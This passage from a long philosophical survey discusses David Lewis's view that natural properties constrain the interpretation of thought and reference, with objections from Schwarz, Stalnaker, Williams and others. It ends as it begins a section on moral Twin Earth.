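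Many philosophers think Putnam begs the question by treating every constraint as a sentence in need of interpretation. Button defends him. As Lieven Decock explains in a review of Button's *The Limits of Realism*, Button directs the argument at realists who believe that even an ideal theory could be radically false. These realists separate a person's private experience from the outside world. Button argues that no constraint on reference can then have any empirical content, and that only magic could single out one interpretation. A realist who worries that her beliefs might all be false is therefore led to worry that her words might not refer to what she thinks they do. Button considers this second worry incoherent because she would need words with determinate reference to express it. He concludes that she should not have accepted the possibility of radical error.

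Lewis has an answer to the charge that his constraint lacks empirical content. He asks what makes a word refer to one thing and not another, and the answer need not be something the speaker could detect. Karl's experience might be just the same whichever properties were natural. But if we can't learn from experience that naturalness constrains reference, the case for it rests on the claim that some constraint must exist and that the alternatives are worse. Button's objection, if it succeeds, would not make those alternatives better, because it applies equally to a causal constraint.

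Shamik Dasgupta raised a different challenge in 2018. Some properties stand to the natural ones as grue and bleen stand to green and blue. We could define a counterpart of naturalness that favours these properties, and a counterpart of the value we see in describing the world in natural terms. We could likewise define a counterpart of reference that connects our words with gerrymandered things. Dasgupta asks for an explanation of why facts about naturalness are objective in a way that facts about its counterpart are not.

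A realist can reply that the existence of a gerrymandered counterpart of mass does not make mass less objective. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why we should care about reference rather than its counterpart. Lewis could say that reference is what we were asking about, but speakers who cared about the counterpart could likewise say that it was what they were asking about.

Lewis also considers an objection to Putnam's starting point, which is that Putnam treats a language as a store of theory, like an encyclopedia, and forgets that people use it to talk to one another. According to the objection, what people mean depends on what they intend and what they expect of each other. Lewis accepts this but doesn't think it removes the difficulty, because intentions and expectations have contents too, and something has to determine those contents.

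## What does naturalness do in the interpretation of thought?

At the end of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis uses the same remedy for thoughts that he had used for words. He holds that some contents are more eligible than others, and that the correct interpretation of Karl assigns him eligible beliefs, desires and intentions unless something counts against doing so.

### Long life and Mondays

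The presumption is part of charity. It applies to the C and V that Karl starts with, and so to his habits of forming beliefs and his basic values.

Suppose Karl gives up smoking. We would ordinarily say he has a basic desire for a long life. Lewis considers a rival interpretation, which gives Karl a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If Karl knows he was born on a Tuesday, either desire gives him a reason to stop. We might try to tell them apart by convincing him that he was born on a Monday. But if he still doesn't smoke, we can keep the rival interpretation by adding that he thinks non-smokers tend to die after an even number of weeks, so that the odd belief makes up for the odd desire, just as it does when we swap worlds.

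The principle of charity favours attributing the desire for a long life. Lewis thinks that to want something is, strictly speaking, to want to have a certain property, so he can compare the two desires by comparing two properties. People who live long resemble one another in a fairly straightforward way. The rival property is shared by people as different as a woman born on a Tuesday who dies at ninety and a baby born on a Monday who dies after two weeks.

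Charity also favours the belief that emeralds are green over the belief that they are grue. Suppose that before Karl sees any emeralds, he thinks it 100 times as probable that they are all green as that they are all grue. Both hypotheses predict that every emerald he examines before 2100 will be green. When he sees one, he therefore scales both probabilities up by the same factor:

C(all green given e) / C(all grue given e) = C(all green) / C(all grue).

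The ratio is still 100 to 1 after he has seen a thousand emeralds. If he had started with a ratio of 1 to 100, he would expect the unexamined ones to be blue after seeing the same thousand. Since his evidence can't change the ratio, an interpreter has to decide which starting ratio to assign him, and the presumption favours the one that makes green more probable.

### The saucer of mud

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis divides these presumptions into three limits, in a passage that Elliott quotes:

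- There are limits to what a person can want for its own sake. Karl might want a saucer of mud to soothe a wasp sting, but "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".
- There are limits to what a person can find plausible before he has any evidence, and so to which hypotheses he will easily come to accept.
- There are limits to what a belief or desire can be about. Especially gruesome contents are ineligible unless something counts in their favour.

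Only the limit on gruesome contents is explicitly about naturalness. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines Mary ordering mushroom soup in a restaurant. We could interpret her as wanting a saucer of mud and believing that ordering mushroom soup will get her one. A saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of soup, so we have to exclude this interpretation by saying that people don't have a basic desire for mud.

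Naturalness counts against interpreting Mary as wanting mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. But Schwarz points out that this desire is even stranger than a desire for mud, so the other requirements of charity may exclude it anyway. He doubts that much would become indeterminate if Lewis dropped naturalness from his account. Elliott also treats naturalness as one factor among several and thinks the attention it has received is mostly a distraction.

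Without a general principle, however, we would need another way to exclude all the gruesome contents. We can't say that Karl's attitudes must resemble ours, because, as Schwarz notes, a theory that explains what it is to have beliefs and desires can't take the contents of our own for granted. He suggests replacing the general principle with its particular instances, such as that people don't have a basic desire for mud and don't believe that soup turns into kangaroos. But there are infinitely many gruesome contents. Naturalness would exclude them all at once, whereas if we went instance by instance, we would exclude the desire about Mondays and still have to exclude one about Tuesdays and one about people born in months with 31 days.

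Schwarz has a better objection to using naturalness as the general principle. Lewis leaves it to fundamental physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, so the principle seems to make physics the final authority on what people believe and want. Lewis meant to draw all his constraints from common sense, but Schwarz doubts that common-sense psychology implies this.

### Winning by default

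Lewis uses an example from Saul Kripke to show how the presumption works when nothing else favours either interpretation. Quaddition gives the same answers as addition unless one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound, in which case the answer is 5. Suppose Karl does his arithmetic homework and has never met a number above the bound. What makes it true that he intends to add rather than quadd?

Lewis thinks Karl can intend to add even if nothing in him favours addition over quadding. Karl may not even be disposed to give the right sum for large numbers, because he might complain that the problem was too hard and put his homework away. But quadding is less natural than adding, because its definition has an extra clause for large numbers. So if Karl's states fit both interpretations equally well, he intends to add.

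He could still intend to quadd. He might explicitly decide to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow onwards. The interpretation on which he intends to add would then fit him badly, and this could outweigh the presumption in favour of the more natural intention. Unless something positive favours the less natural intention, the more natural one can be assigned by default.

### Why Lewis calls the presumption constitutive

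For Lewis, the presumption that people think mostly about fairly natural properties is neither a psychological finding drawn from examining their thoughts nor a daring assumption that interpreters make without evidence. He also rejects the idea that some properties are natural because people happen to think about them.

All of these assume that we could first find out which properties people think about, treating all properties alike, and then see how natural those properties are. Lewis argues that if we treated all properties alike, too many interpretations would do equally well, and there would be no fact about what people think.

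Lewis compares the role of naturalness in interpretation with his theory of laws. Nobody needs to discover that the laws of nature fit into a fairly simple system, because that is part of what makes them laws. Similarly, a belief has a content only if the best interpretation assigns it, and assigning natural contents helps make an interpretation the best. So people's thoughts must tend to have fairly natural contents, though particular thoughts can be exceptions.

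This argument depends on the premise that nothing else would make the contents of our thoughts determinate. Lewis supports it by saying that we have no idea how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally eligible. If Schwarz is right that the rest of charity can make those contents almost fully determinate, the premise is doubtful. Charity as a whole might still be constitutive, but we would have less reason to think naturalness is an essential part of it.

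### The strangers again

Lewis introduced the presumption because swapping equivalent worlds doesn't affect fit, so it should exclude the perverse interpretations that swapping produces. But it doesn't exclude the one on which Karl eats his apple while believing, and hoping, that distant strangers are suffering, because suffering is about as natural as faring well. If we defined faring well as not suffering, its definition would be one symbol longer than that of suffering, so suffering would be slightly more natural by Lewis's suggested rule.

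The swapped interpretation is perverse because it attributes malice to Karl. A defender of naturalness could instead look at his values as a whole. On this interpretation, he may want the people he meets to do well and the people he never meets to suffer, which looks a little like the desire about Mondays. But if Karl wanted the people he meets to do well and didn't care about anyone else, his values would also distinguish between people he meets and people he doesn't, and we could easily believe that someone had them.

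We can get the same result even if Karl receives evidence about the strangers and we leave his beliefs alone. In a variant of the famine case, whether or not Karl sends money, he will later receive a photograph showing the victims either eating or starving. Whichever it shows, he will be 95 per cent sure that it is accurate. The table gives two possible sets of values, omitting the small cost of the money, which is the same for both.

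| | Wants the victims to eat | Wants a pleasant photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of eating, victims eat | 10 | 9.4 |
| Photograph of eating, victims starve | 0 | 11.4 |
| Photograph of starving, victims eat | 10 | −1.4 |
| Photograph of starving, victims starve | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average if the photograph shows eating | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Average if the photograph shows starving | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the right-hand column, for example, the average if the photograph shows eating is 0.95 × 9.4 + 0.05 × 11.4 = 9.5. The averages match in both cases, so the two sets of values give every action the same expected utility. If Karl thinks sending money makes a photograph of people eating likely enough, he sends the money on either interpretation. But in the right-hand column he values a pleasant photograph at 10.8 and the victims' starvation at 2. Neither of these desires is gruesome. People often want photographs,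 though photographs may be a little less natural than meals.

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, reaches a similar conclusion. He observes that we can make almost any beliefs fit a person's behaviour by adjusting the desires we attribute to that person, and that this doesn't seem to require gruesome contents.

We therefore have to use the other parts of charity to choose between these interpretations. We can exclude the malicious ones only by presuming that people have roughly our basic values, which include some goodwill towards strangers. This presumption is harder to defend than the limit on attributing desires for mud, because malice is intelligible and some people are malicious.

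The belief that strangers are suffering is easier to exclude. If most of the people Karl has met are doing well, he can reasonably expect the same of people he hasn't met. Naturalness may help here, since "people do well where Karl can see them and suffer elsewhere" has the same form as grue. But it can't help exclude the values in the right-hand column, because on that interpretation Karl's beliefs are ordinary.

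### An empty world outside the bubble

Even for beliefs, naturalness excludes only some of the perverse interpretations. In Williams's bubble puzzle, if Karl thinks that bread nourishes people inside the bubble and poisons them outside it, his belief is grue-like, and the presumption of naturalness counts against attributing it to him.

But suppose Karl thinks there is nothing outside the bubble. We can state this belief in very natural terms. Lewis gives being spherical, along with unit charge, as an example of a highly natural property, and we can call a region empty without a gerrymandered list of its contents. The belief that space beyond a certain sphere is empty is simple, but absurd for someone with Karl's evidence.

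One might object that the belief isn't simple, because without stars, the light that seems to come from them would have to start at the edge of the bubble, and we would have to describe all of it without explaining it by its sources. This gives Karl a good reason to find the hypothesis implausible, but the reason is that it explains his experience badly, not that it uses gruesome terms. The objection therefore falls under the limit on what a person can find plausible, and Williams's example still shows that a general preference for natural contents can't replace an account of good reasoning.

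### How can naturalness constrain C and V?

Stalnaker also asks how the presumption could apply to thought at all. When we interpret a written theory, we can assign each of its predicates a fairly natural property. But C and V contain no predicates, only numbers assigned to worlds.

Stalnaker considers a test on which a set of worlds can represent everything Karl believes only if some theory whose predicates stand for natural properties could pick it out. He thinks this test would be much weaker than Lewis's constraint on language and would not stop us from assigning Karl different beliefs and adjusting his desires to compensate. "The strangers are suffering" passes it easily.

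Weatherson starts from Lewis's view that the objects of belief are properties. When Karl believes that all emeralds are green, he ascribes to himself the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green. On a rival interpretation, he ascribes to himself the property of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Neither property makes the things that have it alike, since everything in such a world has it. So metaphysical naturalness, which is about objective resemblance and laws, gives little or no reason to prefer either property. Weatherson concludes that Lewis needs epistemic naturalness here. It takes less evidence to make it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue, so it is more charitable to credit Karl with the belief about green.

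This explains the emeralds case well, but it comes close to the view that we should attribute to Karl the beliefs that are reasonable for him. It is also unclear how to extend it to basic desires, since Karl needs evidence to believe that he will live a long time but not to want to. If the desire about Mondays is less eligible than the desire for a long life, epistemic naturalness doesn't obviously explain why.

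### What did Lewis himself believe?

Commentators disagree about whether Lewis thought naturalness also constrains the meanings of words directly. Stalnaker reads global descriptivism, with its restriction to natural properties, as Lewis's main account of how both thought and language get their content.

Stalnaker objects that if every word gets its referent from Karl's total theory, then even a small change in what Karl accepts changes what most of his sentences say. After learning that a neighbour had moved house, Karl would express different beliefs with the same words, and two people who disagreed about anything would disagree about almost everything. Stalnaker also sees a tension between global descriptivism and Lewis's view that beliefs and desires get their contents from how they make behaviour reasonable.

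Schwarz regards this tension as a reason to reject Stalnaker's reading. He argues that Lewis never held global descriptivism, with or without naturalness, because it conflicts with what Lewis wrote about language before and afterwards. On Lewis's usual account, sentences get their truth conditions from conventions of truthfulness. A community could have such conventions for just three sentences, "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining". Global descriptivism could not explain what these sentences mean, because the community has no theory rich enough to determine their meanings.

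Weatherson agrees with Schwarz that naturalness affects language by affecting thought. Suppose Karl has seen many green emeralds and says "all emeralds are green". If "green" meant grue in his language, he would be speaking truthfully only if he believed that all emeralds were grue, and his evidence doesn't make that belief reasonable. Nor would it be reasonable for a listener to believe it on Karl's word, since she knows that he has seen no emeralds that will remain unexamined until 2100. Under the principle of charity, we should not credit either of them with this belief, so "green" means green. We reach this result without directly comparing the two properties as possible referents of the word.

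Schwarz notes one exception. In a 1992 paper, Lewis used naturalness to interpret sentences too long for anyone to use. No conventions cover these sentences, so Lewis gave them the meanings that follow from the most natural extension of the rules for shorter ones. Naturalness plays a direct role in language here, but it concerns rules of grammar, not the referents of words.

Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, reply that Lewis meant what he wrote about words, and attribute to him both global descriptivism and reference magnetism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on how natural the candidate referents are. Their main evidence is his letters. In 1988 he wrote to Peter Forrest, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", where "inegalitarian" means that some properties are more natural than others. A year later he told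 Barry Taylor that some interpretations that make an ideal theory true are not the intended ones. In 2001 he wrote to Mary Kate McGowan that "thought (or language)" cannot have fairly determinate content without reference magnetism, except in some trivial cases.

Janssen-Lauret and MacBride also deny that this conflicts with Lewis's earlier work. He had left open what settles the meanings of words once sentences have their truth conditions, and they say naturalness filled this gap.

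Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, answers that the letters are compatible with his reading. Lewis thought naturalness was the right reply to Putnam on Putnam's own terms, so it isn't surprising that he defended this reply in letters about Putnam. Right after describing his view to Forrest, Lewis says he isn't sure how much further they can go while they join Putnam in ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language.

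Schwarz accepts that one could consistently use conventions to settle the truth conditions of sentences and naturalness to settle the meanings of words. But he points out that this would not answer Putnam, who argued that an ideal theory can't be false. If conventions fix the truth conditions of every sentence, choosing more natural referents for the words can't make an otherwise true sentence false.

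Schwarz admits that a footnote in Lewis's paper *Many, but Almost One* is the strongest evidence against his own reading. Lewis writes there that some things are by nature more eligible than others "to be referents or objects of thought", and that the more eligible ones win by default. He refers the reader to *Putnam's Paradox*. Schwarz suggests that Lewis may have been summarising how naturalness affects the meaning of words indirectly, through thought, but Lewis doesn't mention thought as an intermediate step in the footnote.

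The texts count most clearly against Stalnaker's reading of Lewis on thought. *New Work* interprets thought by fit and charity, and neither requires a total theory written in sentences. In both of his replies to Putnam, Lewis also says that it would be better to begin with thought, or that Putnam leaves thought out. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride accept that for Lewis thoughts must have content before words can.

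The evidence about words is less decisive. Lewis's letters show that he was still relying on naturalness as a constraint on reference in 2001, which makes it hard to believe that he defended it only for the sake of argument. But they don't show that he thought words had a constraint of their own, because a constraint on thought would also affect what words refer to. Schwarz and Weatherson's reading fits better with Lewis's theory as a whole, but the footnote and the letter to Forrest are easier to explain if he also accepted some direct constraint on words.

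## Does a preference for natural referents select the right meanings?

We can assess a theory that prefers natural referents independently of what Lewis thought about words. The best evidence for it comes from cases in which people had false beliefs about what they were discussing.

### Reference despite error

Before Einstein, people believed that whether two events are simultaneous does not depend on how the observer is moving. Special relativity implies that it does. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, observes that we take earlier speakers to have had a false belief about simultaneity, rather than a true belief about some other relation. We prefer to interpret them as sometimes wrong about something interesting, even though with enough ingenuity we could find a complicated relation that made more of what they said true.

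Newton's word "mass" is a harder case. He held that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass does not depend on its speed. According to relativity, no quantity satisfies both principles. Rest mass does not depend on speed, but momentum is velocity times relativistic mass, which includes kinetic energy and so increases with speed. For a planet moving at 30 kilometres per second, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so nothing in Newton's use of the word favoured either. Field therefore thought its reference was indeterminate.

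Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, notes that physicists now usually use "mass" for rest mass, which they find more interesting because it is the same in every frame of reference. So if we say that Newton was talking about mass, we interpret him as having meant rest mass. Williams calls a candidate reference-magnetic if a word refers to it rather than its rival whenever people's use of the word supports both equally.

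This evidence is weaker than it looks. As Williams points out, a causal theory could also explain why Newton meant rest mass, if rest mass alone has the right effects. We also report Newton's beliefs in our own words, so it sounds right to say that he had theories about mass even if his word was indeterminate between two quantities.

Words used by mistaken speakers don't always have natural referents either. Dorr and Hawthorne remark that the errors of astrology don't prevent "being a Gemini" from applying to some people and not others. It applies to people born between late May and late June, who hardly form a natural class, because an agreed rule about dates fixes what the term applies to.

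### Why would physics affect what words mean?

On Lewis's account, what the ancient Romans meant by their words depended partly on how the referents were related to mass, charge and other properties that no Roman had heard of. One could defend this account by arguing that a theory of reference needs no further justification if it makes the right predictions. Williams thinks Lewis's views about simplicity provide a better defence.

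In 1975 Lewis held that the correct grammar for a language is the best one that gives its sentences the right truth conditions. He worried that this made the meanings of words no more objective than our standards for evaluating grammars. His later theory of laws supplied a more objective standard, the simplicity of a theory when it is written in perfectly natural terms.

We can apply this standard to a theory of what words mean. It might contain the clause

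"cat" applies to a thing if and only if it is a cat.

To measure an interpretation's simplicity, we define what each word refers to (cats, for the word "cat") in the language of physics and add up the lengths of the definitions. Interpretations with more natural referents have shorter definitions, so they count as simpler. A preference for natural referents therefore follows from a general preference for simple theories. But this measure can also favour an absurd interpretation.

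### An interpretation about numbers

Putnam's exchange of cats with cherries starts from the ordinary interpretation and adds instructions. If the ordinary definition of a word takes n symbols, the only description we have of its exchanged meaning takes at least n + 1. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, accepts this as a good reply to Putnam's exchanges, but it does not guarantee that every bad interpretation is longer than the ordinary one. He looks for a bad interpretation that we can build without starting from the ordinary one.

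He uses a construction by the logician Leon Henkin, which works for any consistent theory in first-order logic. Suppose a theory contains just two claims: some things are dogs, and some things are not. The construction has four steps:

1. Add a named example for each claim that something exists. We can add "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
2. Add further sentences, without contradiction, until the theory settles every question that we can ask in its vocabulary. If this produces new claims that something exists, repeat the first step.
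3. Assign an object to each name, using the same object for two names only if the theory identifies them. Let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" to 1.
4. Let each predicate apply to the objects whose names the theory applies it to. "Dog" then applies to 0 and nothing else.

Both of the original claims are true on this interpretation, although it has nothing to do with dogs.

Williams understands a community's total theory as all the platitudes its members consider too obvious to question. If this theory could be true in a world with only n things, the construction gives us an interpretation on which everyone in the community is talking about the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Each predicate applies to a finite list of numbers, so we can specify the whole interpretation by writing out the lists. The total length, m, is enormous, but it depends only on the community's theory, not on physics.

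The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on physics. Suppose quarks are fundamental in our world. We can imagine a world that matches ours from the quarks upwards, but where the things that play the role of quarks are made of smaller particles, and those of smaller ones still. With each added layer, the definition of a cat in fundamental terms gets longer.

For example, suppose the lists of numbers take a million symbols, the ordinary interpretation takes 100,000, and each new layer doubles the length of the ordinary interpretation. After four new layers, the ordinary interpretation takes 1.6 million symbols. People in that world accept the same platitudes as we do, and both interpretations make those platitudes true. But the interpretation about numbers is now simpler, so Lewis's measure ranks it higher.

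Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. In one of them, a name like "Karl" might refer to 17. He claims only that the interpretation about numbers would beat every sensible one, not that it would be the best.

This is hard to believe, because the people in that world behave just as we do, and whether they can refer to cats should not depend on whether quarks have parts. Our own world might be Pythagorean too. The lists of numbers would be extremely long, but so would definitions of cats and tables in terms of physics. Williams sees no reason to expect the lists to be longer. On this theory, even if our words do refer to cats and tables, we would have no grounds for thinking so.

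### What the argument needs

Williams's argument depends on several premises:

- An interpretation fits a community if it makes the community's total theory true.
- That theory is consistent and could be true in a world with finitely many things.
- All perfectly natural properties belong to fundamental physics.
- Ordinary words have finite definitions in terms of those properties, and the total length of these definitions measures how eligible an interpretation is.

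Weatherson denies that the argument applies to Lewis, because he thinks Lewis did not explain meaning as use plus naturalness. He regards that formula as a useful but fallible rule of thumb. If conventions give sentences their truth conditions, "it is raining" must be true when it is raining and false when it isn't. An interpretation made of fixed lists of numbers would give the sentence the same truth value whatever the weather. We could make the lists vary with the weather, but then we would have to define rain, and the interpretation would lose the advantage of being shorter.

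Williams suspects that the convention-based theory might face a similar argument, but he does not claim to refute it. He thinks global descriptivism still deserves attention because some philosophers believe that people think in sentences stored in the brain. These philosophers can't use conventions of communication to explain what those sentences mean, but they could try to use global descriptivism.

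We might also object that our own total theory implies that there are infinitely many things, such as numbers or points in space. Williams answers that we can consider a more cautious community whose members have no opinion about this but could still talk about cats. We can use arithmetic to interpret them even if they don't accept it.

### Natural properties at larger scales

If we want to keep eligibility, we can drop the premise that all perfectly natural properties belong to fundamental physics. Williams considers the view that they occur wherever there are laws, causation and objective similarity, including in geology and biology. If being a cat, or something close to it, is perfectly natural, new layers of particles won't lengthen the definition of "cat", so the argument about numbers fails at that step.

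But this solution has several costs:

- If biology has perfectly natural properties, psychology might too, and belief, desire or even reference could be among them. We would then be assuming what Lewis wanted to explain.
- Tables, shoes and most everyday actions don't belong to any science, so we would still need very long definitions for many words.
- Perfectly natural properties are supposed to be independent of one another. Biological properties don't seem to be independent of physical ones, because a perfect physical duplicate of a cat would also be a cat.
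- It can be vague whether an animal belongs to a species. If species are among the basic features of reality, this vagueness would seem to be in the world itself and not only in our language.

Williams also thinks it extravagant to revise our whole view of what is fundamental to explain how language works. The revision is less extravagant for someone who already has other reasons to believe in natural properties at larger scales.

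### Comparing properties without definitions

We could treat "more natural than" as basic instead of measuring naturalness by the length of a definition. Green is simply more natural than grue, and being human is more natural than being something that a permutation matches with a human. There might be no perfectly natural properties, since for every property there could be a more natural one.

The difficulty is that we need to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of properties doesn't tell us how. Williams imagines a language with three predicates and three interpretations, A, B and C. For each predicate, they assign properties that we can rank as follows:

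| | "Rock" | "Tree" | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most natural | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Least natural | C | A | B |

Interpretation A assigns a more natural property than interpretation B to two of the three predicates. B does better than interpretation C on two, and C does better than A on two. If the better interpretation is the one that assigns the more natural property to more predicates, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, so none of them is best.

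Definition lengths avoid this problem because we can add them up. We could also add up degrees of naturalness if properties had them, but that would mean assuming much more than that some properties are more natural than others. Other parts of Lewis's philosophy would also need revision. For example, he used perfectly natural properties to define duplicates, and Williams notes that a later definition, designed to work without them, proved far more problematic.

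### Eligibility and our own concepts

The remaining repair still measures eligibility by definition length but gives up the connection with naturalness. The definitions are written in a language closer to the interpreters' own concepts instead of the language of physics. Williams tests the idea with an extreme version that uses English. "Cat" is then a basic term, so the interpretation on which people talk about cats is very short, however many layers of particles there are.

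English works badly as a standard. Suppose that French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". Because English has a word for green but not for the French shade, the theory would tend to wrongly give "vert" the same meaning as "green". It would also have trouble interpreting beings in a distant environment who talk about things we have no words for. And English contains the words "refers" and "true", so using it to explain reference would be partly circular. Williams thinks that a refined version of English could avoid some of these problems, but the choice of language would remain arbitrary.

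This arbitrariness threatens the objectivity of reference. If English speakers measure eligibility in English and Mandarin speakers in Mandarin, they may assign different referents to the same word of Karl's, and nothing about Karl would make either group wrong. The facts in P would determine what his words refer to only once we specified an interpreter. We could prevent this by choosing English once and for all, but then we would need to explain why English has this special status.

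Williams (2010) raises a similar question about Lewis's own theory. Williams imagines Sensible Sandy, who measures eligibility in natural terms, and Crazy Cate, who replaces each of those terms with a scrambled counterpart. Williams argues that the choice between them may ultimately be a matter of convention, though Lewis could say that one convention is objectively the best. It is harder to see what would make English the best choice.

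How much this matters depends on whether reference explains anything. Field compared it with chemical valence, which helps explain how elements combine. A list of the elements with their valences would not explain what valence is. If reference has a similar role in explaining what people do, we should not accept a theory of reference that rests on a list of English concepts. But perhaps only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter for explaining behaviour. In that case, conventions could settle the truth conditions objectively, and we would lose less by letting our own concepts settle what individual words refer to. This would largely return Lewis to his 1975 position.

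### A universe with two halves

Some rival interpretations tie with the ordinary one on all of these measures. Williams reports that Hawthorne, who commented on his argument in *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007), had pressed him about symmetrical cases, in which a bad interpretation is as natural as the ordinary one.

Suppose the universe has two perfectly matching halves, so that everything in one half has a twin in the other. We can reinterpret each name to refer to the twin of its usual referent. In the cat and cherry example, we had to give the predicates strange new meanings to compensate. Here we can leave them all unchanged, because whenever Karl is taller than Mary, his twin is taller than hers. The true sentences stay true, and no predicate becomes less natural.

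Williams answers that we should also count words like "I". On the ordinary interpretation, "I" refers to the speaker, while on the rival one it refers to the speaker's twin, which takes slightly longer to define. He thinks this kind of reply also handles another of Hawthorne's examples, which would otherwise raise a problem about what words mean in the actual world.

A preference for natural referents doesn't help with some mathematical cases. Mathematicians use "i" for a square root of −1, but −1 has another square root, −i. If we swap the two throughout the complex numbers, all the truths about adding and multiplying them stay true. Williams suggests that we might accept indeterminacy about which root "i" refers to. This is easier to accept than indeterminacy about whether "Karl" refers to a man or a number.

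### Can we tell which interpretation is more natural?

Even if naturalness helps to settle what words mean, we may be unable to use it to find out what they mean. Suppose Karl's watch stopped at eight last night, and he looks at it at exactly eight this morning. His belief that it is eight is true, and he has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time. Weatherson argued in an earlier paper that "knowledge" might still mean justified true belief, because our judgements about such cases could be mistaken and justified true belief might be the most natural of the candidate meanings.

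An opponent can reply that knowledge is itself a natural state, and that justified true belief only approximates it. Nobody can settle this by defining both in terms of physics and comparing the lengths of the definitions. Our judgements about which is more natural are likely to depend on our views about what "knowledge" means, so they can't independently test those views.

The theory is also hard to test on particular words because Lewis left vague how much naturalness counts against use. "Jade" applies to two minerals with different chemical compositions, jadeite and nephrite. Lewis can say that people's use of the word for both minerals outweighs the greater naturalness of either one. If the word had turned out to apply only to jadeite, he could have said that naturalness outweighed use. Without an independent way to set the weights, the theory is compatible with both results.

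Lewis was asking what makes an interpretation correct, not how to discover it, so none of this refutes him. But it reduces the support his theory gets from examples. The example of "mass" supports his theory only if we can judge that rest mass is more natural without relying on what we think Newton meant. We can judge confidently that green is more natural than grue, but we are less confident about the closer cases that divide philosophers.

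### Starting with good reasons

We could rely less on naturalness to fix what words mean if thoughts already had detailed contents. Suppose people by convention assent to "that square is red" only when they have a belief about that square and the property of being red. Williams observes that such conventions would leave little room to reinterpret the words one by one. But we would then need to explain how thoughts get their contents.

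Williams offers an explanation in his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*. He begins with perception and action. Following Karen Neander, he holds that perceptual states get their contents from their biological functions. If a state in Karl's visual system has the function of responding to round things, it represents something as round. The correct interpretation of Karl's beliefs and desires is then the one that makes him most substantively rational, meaning that he responds well to the reasons he has. Coherence is not enough for this, because someone could coherently believe that the world ends just beyond the horizon even though ordinary experience gives him no reason to think so.

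This theory excludes the following interpretations:

- When Karl sees a cat, he has a reason to believe that there is a cat in front of him, and no reason to form a belief about the number 17. We can therefore reject the interpretation about numbers without measuring any definitions.
- Karl's evidence doesn't support the belief that there is only empty space outside his bubble, even though we can state that belief in natural terms.
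- If people have good reason to care about whether others eat, and little reason to want pleasant photographs for their own sake, the theory favours the ordinary interpretation of Karl's donation to famine relief.

The theory doesn't imply that people's beliefs are always true, since Karl can have good reason to believe a watch that has stopped. Naturalness still has a limited role, because explanations in terms of gerrymandered properties are usually poor. If Karl uses his concept of green to explain and predict things, he reasons better if the concept stands for green than if it stands for grue. A concept that he doesn't use for explanation or prediction, such as the concept of being a Gemini, need not stand for anything natural.

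Williams has to assume that some reasons are objectively better than others. If the correct interpretation determined what counts as a good reason, the account would be circular. Lewis also wanted the physical facts to settle what Karl thinks, so facts about good reasons must either depend on physical facts or be the same in every possible world. Williams also looks for the most rational interpretation, whereas Lewis required only a modicum of rationality. So Williams needs to show that his theory does not wrongly attribute good reasons to someone who is merely flustered or malicious.

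### Starting with experience

Adam Pautz, in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, argues that interpretation should start with conscious experience. When Karl looks at a tomato, what his experience is like already makes it an experience of something red and round. We can assign it this content without interpreting his behaviour or appealing to the biological function of his brain state. We then assign him the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what he does, given his experiences.

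The difference from Williams's theory matters for a creature with no biological history. Suppose a physical duplicate of Karl came into existence by chance a moment ago and is looking at a tomato. Its brain states have acquired no functions through evolution or learning, so a theory that relies on such history implies that they don't represent anything as round. But if the duplicate has the same experience as Karl, it seems to have the same reason to believe that something round is in front of it. A theory that starts with experience can explain this, and it excludes any interpretation on which Karl or his duplicate takes the tomato to be square.

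Experience excludes fewer of the interpretations that troubled Lewis. Karl could have the same experiences whether he hoped that distant strangers were faring well or suffering, so we still need charity or an account of good reasons to determine which hope he has. If his evidence consists only of what he experiences, his bubble is also smaller, which leaves more for those principles to settle.

Pautz's approach assumes that we can explain conscious experience and its content independently of belief and desire. Lewis wanted to derive the whole mind from physical facts, so the approach would answer only part of his original question unless we could also say how those facts determine what Karl's experience is like. It also implies that a being with no experiences would lack this source of content, however sensibly it behaved.

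## Do moral words refer to natural properties?

Some of the best evidence for reference magnetism comes from speakers who were wrong about what they were discussing, such as physicists writing about simultaneity before Einstein. Moral words may provide similar evidence. Two communities can differ so much about what is right that at least one of them must be badly mistaken, yet they still seem to be talking about the same thing. Several philosophers have tried to explain this by arguing that a single property is natural enough that both communities' moral words refer to it.

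"Natural" has another meaning in moral philosophy, where naturalists hold that moral facts are ordinary facts of the kind that the sciences study. For Lewis, naturalness is a matter of objective resemblance, and reference magnetism concerns only this sense. A property can be natural in either sense without being natural in the other. Grue, for example, is not natural in Lewis's sense, though nothing about grue things is supernatural. Someone could also believe that all good things resemble one another in some deep way, but that no science could ever discover goodness.

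### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, adapted a thought experiment of Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", and their word refers to it, while ours refers to H₂O. An inhabitant who says "water isn't H₂O" is therefore not contradicting us.

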